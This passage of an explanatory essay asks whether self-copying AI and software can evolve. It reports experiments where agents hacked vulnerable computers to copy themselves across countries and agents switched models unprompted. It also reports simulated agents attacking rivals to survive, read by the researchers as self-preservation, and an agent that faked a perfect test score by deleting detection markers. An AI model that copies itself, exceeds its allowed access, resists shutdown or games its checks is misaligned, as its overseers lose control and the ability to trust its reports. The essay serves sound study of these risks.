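| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
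| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

No population came close to a perfect controller, despite the large rewards for improvement. The share of viable organisms fell over time, from about 90% at the start to 75% at the lowest mutation rate and 26% at the second highest. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. The code for copying takes up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 bytes, so most weight changes that affected the text damaged that code. Unlike the lineage that perfected its controller, these organisms could not direct mutations to the part that needed improvement.

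Another 12 populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly every viable organism, the same two-character error had turned most of the mutation instruction into a comment. The program still copied the weights but no longer changed any of them, so its offspring were identical to it. Programs that never mutated also won in the Avida experiments. Under the model of fatal mutations from those experiments, if one weight change in ten were fatal, an organism that made 1.1 changes per copy would lose about 10% of its offspring, and a rival that made none would have about 11% more surviving offspring.

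All 12 populations found this solution independently, but they had started from the same weights, so that particular error may have been an easy one for this network to make. The reason it succeeded is more general, since most mutations were harmful and the organisms could stop them with a single change.

Hintze tried to prevent freezing by giving zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent. All 80 populations in this test died out. At the lowest mutation rate, though, only about 3 in 100 copies would contain any change, so the rule alone would eliminate nearly all offspring.

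An earlier experiment suggests that freezing is not inevitable. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and to copy 100-bit strings. Each network then copied its own genome, a 100-bit string that encoded its design, and its copying errors became mutations. A population of 1,000 networks evolved for 6,000 generations. The average number of mutations per copy fell 175-fold, to 0.04, but did not reach zero. New variants continued to take over, about once every 585 generations late in the experiment.

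Two design choices probably helped. Every network had to learn to copy from scratch, so no single change could make copying perfect. Shvartzman and Ram also used a separate network, trained to tolerate small errors, to translate genomes into designs, so mutations were less often fatal. However, they thought the mutation rate might have fallen further with more time, so their experiment does not rule out that copying would slowly approach perfection.

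### Deliberate changes to weights

A language model can also change its weights through deliberate edits rather than random mutation. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights and its graded answers to maths problems. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Five of eight reported sessions ended without an edit, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

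The same month, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a much smaller model by editing 0.016% of its weights, raising its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* compares this to genetic engineering, and ordinary training to natural selection. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted in the article, thinks the ability probably depends on the model having learned from similar experiments that humans had done earlier.

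A lineage that made edits like these could avoid most of the damage that random changes cause. But neither experiment involved reproduction. In the experiment by Fan and his colleagues, every session began with the original weights, so improvements did not accumulate even within one model.

### What a real language model can teach its child

The models in Hintze's evolution experiments did little besides memorise a genome. He also tested whether a general-purpose language model could reproduce, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights. It is among the smallest available, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A genome could not contain all that text, and the model doesn't store it word for word, so the child has to learn from text that its parent generates.

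This genome is 14,258 bytes long. It writes one program that collects samples of the parent's text and another that trains a child on them. The child has the same design as its parent but starts with random weights. At each position in a text, it learns to match all the probabilities that the parent assigns to the next token, because these convey more information than the chosen token alone. At regular intervals, it also practises writing out the genome. Qwen3-0.6B-Base was too small to write such a genome, so Hintze first fine-tuned it to produce one.

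With 2 billion tokens of the parent's text, the child copied the genome well. Of 16 offspring genomes, 13 worked and 11 of those were exact. It acquired much less of the parent's ability:

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Attempts at easy programming tasks that passed | 81% | 39% |
| Attempts at medium tasks that passed | 64% | 14% |
| Attempts at hard tasks that passed | 34% | 0% |

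On seven standard benchmarks, the child's margin over random guessing was 36% of its parent's. The child answered half of the questions on which its parent had the highest confidence and a quarter of the others.

This child took about two days to make on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would have about two thirds of its parent's knowledge and take 10 to 16 days to make. Making 100 such children on one consumer card would take about four and a half years. The data do not show whether more training would eventually close the gap with the parent, because the best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's margin on the benchmarks but a straight line fits about equally well.

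He also did not show that a real language model can sustain a lineage. A child trained on 800 million tokens produced a working genome, which was used to train a grandchild. But that genome set the grandchild's training at only 100 million tokens, and none of the grandchild's offspring were viable. A larger setting might have produced a fertile grandchild, but it would have required more computation.

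Even with enough computing, each generation of teaching would probably lose something. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, explains the loss with a standard model of genetic drift, in which rare variants vanish by chance. Treat knowledge as a list of separate items, and let a child learn from *n* random samples of its parent's output. Any item missing from the samples is lost to the child and all its descendants. If diversity *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen items differ, then after *t* generations it has fallen on average to

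H₀ × (1 − 1/n)^t

Adding some real data in every generation prevents most of this decline. When real samples are a small minority, adding *m* of them per generation preserves 2*m* / (2*m* + 1) of the original diversity. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, however much of the parent's output the child also receives.

Rare knowledge is much harder to protect than overall diversity. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 real samples, drawing 10,000 samples gives only a 63% chance of including it. The model is also simpler than any trained network. In one of Gilestro's experiments, an image-generating network needed about 10% real data to keep all its categories, compared with the simple model's estimate of about 5%.

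Hintze assumed that a lineage of replicators would have no fresh supply of real text. That was true inside his box, but a program with internet access could download some. For such a program, the computation needed for training may be a more serious obstacle than the gradual loss of knowledge. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, so training a child of that size on the same amount of text would take about 45 times as much computation.

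### The untested method: copy, then fine-tune

A model could avoid most of this cost by copying its weights exactly and then fine-tuning the copy. The offspring would start with all the knowledge stored in its parent's weights. It would also inherit a collection of training texts, change some of them, and train on the revised collection. Offspring whose changes helped them obtain more resources could make more copies of themselves, and both the revised texts and the retrained weights would pass to the next generation.

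Parts of this process already exist. In SEAL, a system Adam Zweiger and colleagues described in 2025, a language model writes its own training data and then learns from it. Other researchers have bred populations of models by merging or mutating their weights. Hintze knows of no system in which models inherit, mutate and select a collection of training texts, and he did not build one.

He would call the result Lamarckian self-modification rather than Darwinian evolution. But Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection can also work on variation that is not random, and if so, that distinction is too sharp.

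The frozen populations suggest one reason the process might stop. A model that skipped fine-tuning would produce exact copies sooner and with less computation. Unless the changes from fine-tuning brought an advantage within a few generations, models that copied themselves without learning anything new could take over the population.

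## AI agents that copy themselves or must pay for their own computing

In tests, several AI agents have copied a model's weights to another computer. An agent is a language model connected to software, often called a harness, that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps. A working copy therefore needs the weights, the harness and a computer powerful enough to run them.

Reports of "self-replicating AI" often fail to distinguish three achievements: copying an agent's files to another computer, starting the copy and keeping it running, and producing copies that differ in ways their own offspring inherit. As Hintze notes, a perfect copy does not evolve. Agents have copied their files many times and started working copies in test networks, but there is very little evidence of inherited differences.

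### Copies that run and make more copies

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself and concluded that their models posed little risk of doing so. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gave agents the whole task instead. An agent succeeded if it created a separate, running copy with the same abilities on another device it had access to. The researchers built 32 agents from different models and gave each ten tries, without step-by-step instructions.

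Eleven of the 32 AI systems tested could copy themselves. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. It succeeded in one of ten tries, and a model with 123 billion weights succeeded in seven of ten, though ten tries are too few to measure the rates precisely. Pan and colleagues mainly used models whose weights anyone can download. If an agent depends on a model on a company's server, so does its copy, and both stop when the company switches off the server.

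The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, also from 2025, tested separate skills in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that the models had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long periods.

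Air and colleagues, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps and added a harder one. Their agents had to break into the target computer, which the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable, before they could install anything on it. These are some of the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model directing the copying | Model it installed | Successful runs |
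|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Refusals were common for some models. Qwen3.5 122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

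The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* highlighted the rise in the success rate from 6% to 81% within a year. But Claude Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, so in those runs it copied Qwen instead of itself, much as the enzyme in Spiegelman's test tube copied RNA. A copy of Qwen would then have to make further copies without Claude's help, at Qwen's lower success rate.

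Copies of Qwen could make further copies. When the researchers used one copy as the starting point for the next attack, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate run, they gave an agent in Canada a single prompt and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a computer in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still working.

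An agent's fitness depends on how often its attempts to copy itself succeed and how many it makes before someone shuts it down. If 19% succeed, each copy must average more than five attempts, or its line will shrink. If 6% succeed, it must average about 17. Palisade's public simulator produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, but it assumes an endless supply of targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. In their tests, the target computers had weak defences and the agents did not have to search for them. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, points out that sending around 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would be hard to hide.

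Smaller models would be easier to move and could run on cheaper machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps for copying but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected a population of such models to take days to double, much longer than in Palisade's simulation.

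The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. This seems right, since a small device directed by a model on another machine has not yet been shown to make a copy by itself. The forecast may still turn out to be correct.

Outside a laboratory, a copy needs lasting access to a powerful computer. Albeu reports that renting one usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. It also reports that when agents have gone beyond their test environments, engineers have so far contained them by switching off the models. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested to TechCrunch that unauthorised copying might be easier inside an AI company, which already has the servers and software for running large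 models.

### What one copy could have that another lacks

In Palisade's run across four countries, each agent passed on the same weights, harness and prompt. Its copies could still behave differently, because language models generate text partly at random. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes research on agent-driven worms in which several copies retry a computer that an earlier copy failed to enter, each with new reasoning. This gives the group more chances to succeed. But a copy's offspring inherit the reasoning that worked only if the copy saves it and passes it on.

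Agents have several places to save such differences. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, suggest that descendants could inherit prompts, memory files and configurations, and that edits to this text could act as mutations. The main candidates are:

| Part of an agent | How copies could come to differ |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A person or an agent rewrites the prompt |
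| Stored memory | Each copy records different experiences |
| Tools and settings | A copy adds a program or changes its configuration |
| Choice of model | A copy connects its harness to a different language model |
| Fine-tuned weights | A copy trains further on new data |

An agent can make some of these changes without retraining. Najarro and colleagues describe an experiment in which six agents kept their identities, routines and memories in text files that they could edit while they ran. Their behaviour changed without any change to their weights. Collins (2026) reports in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* that agents in tests switched to a different underlying model although nobody had told them to. Such a switch replaces billions of weights at once, but the new weights already work, so it need not be as harmful as billions of random mutations.

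Agents can also pick up instructions and tools from agents that are not their parents. This could spread a useful change faster than reproduction does, but most shared material may go unused. Ye (2026) studied 128,000 agents and 1.5 million items on EvoMap, a network where agents publish material for other agents to reuse, and found that other agents never reused 98% of the items. That alone doesn't rule out selection, because most new variants in any population disappear. The other 2% is about 30,000 items, but their reuse would count as adaptation only if agents chose them because they worked better and later items built on them.

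For now, the copying tests show reproduction without evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who worry about evolving AI, agree in *Reply to Boudry* that self-copying by current systems is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to evolution that nobody controls.

### Agents that die when their energy runs out

A copy would also have to compete with other copies for computing power. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied how language-model agents behave when they are short of something they need to stay alive. The simulated world was a 30-by-30 grid with food on some squares.

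Each agent is a language model that receives a description of its surroundings and chooses an action. Staying still uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2 and producing an offspring uses 150, while a square with food supplies 50. Agents can give energy to others or kill them and take their energy. The agents were not given survival as a goal in the prompt, but they were told that an agent without energy would die and that agents could "attack and kill" one another.

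When food was plentiful and agents could not share or attack, those based on GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The researchers tested only this model in this experiment because the growing population made it expensive to run. They later allowed sharing and attacks in populations of up to 60. Over 1,000 steps, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little.

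The most cited result comes from a harsher test, in which two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Attacks with the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing, without that sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
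| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each entry. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

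In another experiment, agents had to fetch treasure within 20 steps. Three models always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when they had to cross deadly poison. Three others, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, crossed every time. The researchers interpret refusal as self-preservation overriding the task. But the prompt warned that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon", so some agents may have stayed away because they expected to die before reaching the treasure.

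The main objection to calling any of this a survival instinct is that language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about starving people who share, steal or kill. An agent may simply continue the kind of story that its prompt suggests. Masumori and Ikegami themselves think that models absorb habits of reasoning about survival from human text during training. They leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o, if it is real, fits the idea that the agents respond to the type of story they seem to be in.

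The origin of the attacks matters less for natural selection than whether attacking gives an agent more offspring and whether those offspring inherit the tendency to attack. Neither condition held in the two-agent test. An agent that killed its neighbour gained at most about 20 units, which would let it stand still for 20 more steps but was far less than the 150 it needed to reproduce. All agents of one type shared the same weights and basic prompt, so the differences between GPT-4o and Claude came from their training, before the simulation began. In Jha and colleagues' soups of random programs, by contrast, selection between inherited variants determined how common theft became.

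Other simulations let agents pass things on. Najarro and colleagues describe TerraLingua, in which agents have limited resources and lifespans, but the things they make remain after they die and later agents use them. Information can therefore accumulate even though the models' weights never change.

### Earning enough to reproduce

Real AI agents need computing, which costs money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first level, a human sponsor pays all the costs, and at the second, the agent earns enough to cover them. At the third, it can also use its earnings to set up copies with other computing providers, so shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others. At the fourth, a fully independent agent would also revise its own strategies and code as conditions changed.

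An agent supports itself if its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, including failed attempts and transaction fees. Its lineage persists if new copies start faster than people can take them down.

Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. In a 2025 test, a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5% of complete freelance projects, such as architectural designs and 3D animations. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another system could reportedly run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. These figures suggest an agent could roughly break even, but they come from different systems and leave out other costs.

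Selection would be very strong near that break-even point. Suppose an agent earns $200 a week, spends $168 on computing and needs one week's running costs to set up a copy. It saves $32 a week and can afford a copy after a little over five weeks. A variant that earns as much at half the running cost saves $116 a week and needs $84 for a copy, so it can reproduce in about five days, roughly seven times as fast. Like Tierra's short programs, agents that are cheap to run could spread even if they were less capable in other ways.

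How strongly an agent's own performance affects its number of offspring depends on who keeps the money it earns. Qu and colleagues compare copies with separate wallets, copies that share a wallet with their developer, and a mixed system in which each copy pays a kind of tax. In a shared wallet, a successful copy's earnings can pay for an unsuccessful one, which weakens the link between performance and offspring. Qu and colleagues expect developers to favour shared or mixed wallets at first because these bring them income.

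### Spore.fun's five generations

The best-documented attempt to breed agents that pay for their own computing is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024. Each agent had a memory, a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. When created, it issued a "meme coin", a token that is worth only what traders will pay for it, and used the proceeds to rent computing. If its tokens reached a total market value of $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If they didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to destroy itself.

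*Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) covers the experiment from January to April 2025, using the founder's 17,214 social media posts, transaction records and interviews with two developers. All agents used the same language model. Each child agent inherited a template with settings such as how often to post, how to phrase prompts and when to trade. The design called for random changes to these settings at each birth.

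The founder had two children, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one agents. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67 and 0.25. By 18 May 2025, only the founder was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

This record offers little clear evidence of natural selection. Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted a lot of money almost immediately, during a boom in meme coins, before traders could have learned much about either agent. If an agent reproduced because traders were excited that week, and not because of its settings, its success was luck rather than selection by Godfrey-Smith's standard. Fourteen agents are also too few to distinguish a small advantage from chance.

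Adam and Eve had identical code, despite the plan for random mutations, but they came to differ as two weeks of different conversations filled their memories with different material. When a developer proposed letting the community add traits to their offspring, Adam posted that he wanted no such human involvement, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' memories and the randomness of language models, not to conscious choice. A person, Tong, then wrote a memo with separate rules for the two lines of descendants, which made the difference something their offspring could inherit.

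People also controlled much else. Automated traders called snipers bought new tokens as soon as they appeared, which ruined the launches of some young agents. Developers wrote and installed each of the defences that followed, though Hu and Rong compare these defences to an evolutionary arms race. The developers could also use a kill switch to shut down any agent. The social media platform X limited how often the agents could post, and users learned to fill an agent's memory with insults until it repeated them. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that people who held a parent's tokens could vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the experiment did not achieve open-ended evolution.

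In February 2026, a developer known as Sigil released software for a successor, the "automaton", an agent meant to own its computer, earn enough to cover its costs, improve its own code and replicate, under the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Sigil claimed that the automaton could do all this without a human, but also bought more servers for the project and invited other programmers to improve the code. Bankless points out that an agent that regularly wakes up to check for work must pay for a language model each time, whether or not it finds any. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of how many automatons have covered their costs or how many generations they have produced.

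### Four decades of computer worms

Self-copying software has existed on real networks since the 1980s. A computer virus attaches itself to other programs or files, while a worm spreads from computer to computer on its own. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls viruses and worms a decades-long natural experiment. They have not taken over the internet despite billions of potential targets, and he expects runaway AI agents to face the same endless contest with the security industry.

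The kinds of malicious software in circulation have changed a great deal, and *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compares 25 years of these changes to one plant community replacing another on a piece of land. But one kind of malware can replace another without descending from it. Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször wrote in *Darwin inside the machines* (2011) that, as far as they knew, people had engineered every new virus. An earlier review by Eugene Spafford had also found no evolution of new functions in such programs.

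Some computer viruses change their code as they copy themselves. *Metamorphism* (2026) gives the computer scientist Fred Cohen's formal definition, under which a virus evolves if a chain of copying steps leads from it to a different virus. This requires less than evolution by natural selection does, because the new version need not do anything new or reproduce at a different rate. Typically, a programmer has written a routine that rearranges the code to hide it from security software, and the virus still does what it did before.

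Worms face scarcity and selection, since vulnerable computers are limited and security software removes the copies it recognises. But worms lack a good supply of useful inherited changes. *Taking the redpill* (2011) summarises the argument of Iliopoulos and his co-authors that the machine code of ordinary PCs allows too few harmless mutations for new functions to develop. A lineage can collect harmless changes until some combination of them becomes useful, but not if nearly every change is fatal.

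The five questions have different answers for worms and for the two kinds of agent:

| Question | Agents in copying tests | Spore.fun | Worms and viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it copy? | Weights, harness and prompt | A template of settings, run with a shared language model | Its program code |
| Where does variation come from? | No inherited variation shown | Planned random changes, memory, token holders' votes and developers' patches | Human authors, and disguise routines they wrote |
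| What is scarce? | Suitable computers | Traders' money, which pays for computing | Vulnerable computers |
| What decides which copies persist? | Success at copying, until researchers end the test | Token prices, under the developers' rules and kill switch | Security software and the people who run it |
| Does adaptation accumulate? | No | No evidence over five generations | Only through human authors |

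The history of computer worms is good evidence that copying and competition alone do not produce new abilities, even over decades. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because much of what an agent could pass on is ordinary text. A misspelt word in a prompt or memory file seldom stops an agent from working, whereas one wrong byte can disable a worm. An agent could also improve its files on purpose, for instance by recording which methods had earned money, instead of relying on chance copying errors.

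It is uncertain whether such changes would mostly help. Qu and colleagues warn that agents can lose abilities when they revise their own memories, prompts or strategies, and that small errors build up over long tasks. An agent that tests each change and discards the bad ones would have an advantage, but it would have to pay for the testing.

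## How lines of machines designed by people differ from evolving lineages

Computer worms gained new abilities because people rewrote them, and most other machines change in the same way. Engineers designing a new car keep some features of earlier cars and change others. Darwin called the equivalent pattern in organisms "descent with modification". But designed machines differ from organisms in where new variants come from, how many sources a variant can inherit from, what decides which variants persist, and who makes the copies.

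The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge has studied these differences using cornets, brass instruments that look like short trumpets. He owns more than 500 of them, the oldest from the 1820s, and has compared them much as he compares fossils.

### Foresight and blind error

Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. In *Material Cultural Evolution*, a 2004 interview, Barnet and Eldredge contrast this with "directed variation", in which people create variants for a purpose. A designer judges a variant while imagining it, and rejects many ideas before anyone builds them. Eldredge acknowledges that accidents occasionally lead to useful products, and that ideas can come to an inventor unprompted, somewhat like mutations.

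Designers can make larger jumps than evolution because they can plan ahead. Evolution can lengthen a mammal's tail only if its ancestors already had one. By contrast, the transistor did the same job as the vacuum tube but did not develop from it through a series of intermediate devices. The Avida lineage that evolved the hardest logic function first went through a mutation that cut its fitness by more than half, a stage that an engineer could have worked past on paper.

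Designers can know how a machine will work without knowing whether it will spread. Between about 1900 and the First World War, American makers brought out cornets with a wide variety of valves and tubing, and most of these designs soon disappeared. Selection therefore explains part of the history of cornets, even though makers had introduced almost all of the variation on purpose.

### Why a family tree fits cornets badly

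Most animals and plants inherit from one or two parents, while a designer can take features from any machine, including a competitor's. Eldredge tested how much this matters by recording 17 features of each of 36 cornets and giving the data to the computer program he used for trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. The program produces a tree that branches step by step for trilobites, but the cornet tree had long flat lines from which many models appeared at once.

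Two features are enough to show the problem. Early cornets had a type of piston valve called the Stölzel valve, and the bell, the flared end of the tube, was to the right of the valves. A newer type, the Périnet valve, was in use by 1843, and around 1855 a Paris maker moved the bell to the left. Other makers then did the same on cheap cornets that still had the old valves:

| | Bell on the right | Bell on the left |
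|---|---|---|
| **Stölzel valves** | From the 1820s | After about 1855 |
| **Périnet valves** | By 1843 | From about 1855 |

If each new feature had arisen once, passed only from parent to offspring, and never been lost, at most three of these four combinations could exist. All four do, so a family tree can account for them only if a feature arose twice or a lineage lost it. In reality, makers copied the feature from one line to another.

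For this reason, Ilya Tëmkin and Eldredge presented the history of 39 cornets as a network in a 2007 study. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, explains that they built two trees by different methods and a network from the measured differences between instruments. They then drew the network's cross-links onto one tree and removed any link that no feature in the other tree supported. The blogger doubted that anyone else could repeat this procedure, which is a good reason to distrust individual links. The general finding doesn't depend on those links, though, because patents, advertisements and dated instruments provide separate evidence of copying.

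Organisms don't always fit a tree either, because distantly related bacteria exchange genes and some plant species interbreed. *The Pleasures and Perils of Darwinizing Culture (with phylogenies)* describes both cultural and biological evolution as often far from tree-like. Designed lines and evolving lineages therefore differ in degree, though the difference is large between cornets and mammals.

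Designers can also reuse designs from machines that nobody makes any more. Cornets with a deep bend in the tube, known as a shepherd's crook, almost disappeared around 1900, but makers now produce them again. *Machine Evolution*, an essay on an online forum, points out that engineers can store a design outside the machine, so a forgotten idea can return without any ancestor in the previous generation. By contrast, the passenger pigeon was lost when the last bird died in 1914, and a gene that vanishes from a population returns only if mutation recreates it.

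### Who chooses, and who makes the copies

Makers and buyers both decided which cornet designs lasted. Tools for a new model were expensive and took up space, so makers produced only a few models that they expected to sell. Buyers wanted instruments of consistent quality, and models that their friends or famous musicians played. Taste mattered as much as performance. The popularity of the leading Victorian design collapsed around 1900, although Eldredge could find no war, economic slump or manufacturing advance to explain it. He thinks people wanted something modern for the new century.

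Animals' reproduction can also depend on another creature's choice, as when peahens choose peacocks partly by their tails. But a cornet's performance affects its reproduction less directly. If it plays well, someone may buy another, the maker may earn more, and the maker may then decide to build more of that model. People can stop this process at any step. In Tierra, a program that copies itself faster has more copies without anyone's approval.

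A cornet also does nothing to produce the next one. Workers make both from the same plans, so a dent in the first has no effect on the second. The information in plans and instruments "just sits there", as Eldredge says, until people copy or change it. Mass production differs from cloning, to which *Machine Evolution* compares it, because a clone grows from a parent's cells and a new cornet has no parent.

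Machines made in factories have a design advantage over organisms, which must carry everything they need to reproduce. A cornet, for example, only has to play music. The programs in the soups of random code had a similar advantage because they were copied automatically.

### Inheritance among two million AI models

AI models that developers publish for others to adapt are closer to organisms than cornets are, because a new model often starts from an exact copy of an older model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) builds family trees from records of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public website for such models. Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. In one smaller family, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, only two have children of their own.

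To measure family resemblance, the researchers compared the models' metadata, the labels that record a model's licence, languages, task and similar details. For each pair of models, they calculated a similarity score from the terms in the labels, giving rare terms more weight. They included only fine-tuned models with one recorded parent and left out merges, which combine two or more models and which they liken to sexual reproduction.

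Among models on Hugging Face, parents and children were much more alike than randomly chosen pairs, but siblings were even more alike. If mutations were random and independent, siblings would be less alike than parents and children. For example, if each child changed a random 15% of its parent's labels, it would share 85% with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Siblings on Hugging Face instead tend to change in the same direction from their parent.

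The researchers found such directions in several traits:

- **Licences:** The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. The changes mostly led from restrictive commercial licences towards more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. One ordering of the 20 most common licences accounts for 84% of the changes, compared with about half if they had been random.
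- **Languages:** Children listed fewer languages than their parents, and most of the change was towards English.
- **Tasks:** The task label changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering.
- **Documentation:** A child's description was about half as long as its parent's.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are responding to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, but their results don't show selection. If most developers choose a permissive licence when they publish a model, permissive licences will become more common even if models that have them produce no more descendants than others. To show selection, someone would have to find that a trait caused models to have more descendants.

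Some of the resemblance may also come from shared software. About 30% of adapted models have documentation marked as automatically generated, and the researchers warn that changes to the website affect what developers report. They compared the models' labels and descriptions, not their weights, so the study is good evidence that developers pass on and change these descriptions in consistent directions, but it doesn't show how the models' abilities change.

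### Agents that rewrite their own code

In the cases so far, people create the variants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents do it themselves. The name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change will help. As *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) explains, the newer system tests changes instead of proving them. It starts with one coding agent and then repeats four steps:

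1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher test scores and fewer offspring are more likely to become parents.
2. The parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model inside the agents stayed the same while the code around it improved, for example with better tools for editing files. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent did worse, so part of the gain came from the archive, which let the system return to designs it had passed over.

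The agents decide what to change, but the researchers chose the tests and wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. No agent can modify those rules, though it can exploit a weak test. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an agent that was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. It got a perfect score by deleting the markers the test used to detect these claims.

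An agent's high score also doesn't guarantee good offspring. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measure is closer to biological fitness than the agent's own score.

On the five questions, the cases compare as follows:

| Question | Cornets | Fine-tuned models | Darwin Gödel Machine |
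|---|---|---|---|
| What does it copy? | Nothing, since factories build from plans | Nothing, since developers copy the weights | An agent's code, with the system's help |
| Where does variation come from? | Makers' ideas and borrowed features | Further training and developers' choices | Agents' edits to their own code |
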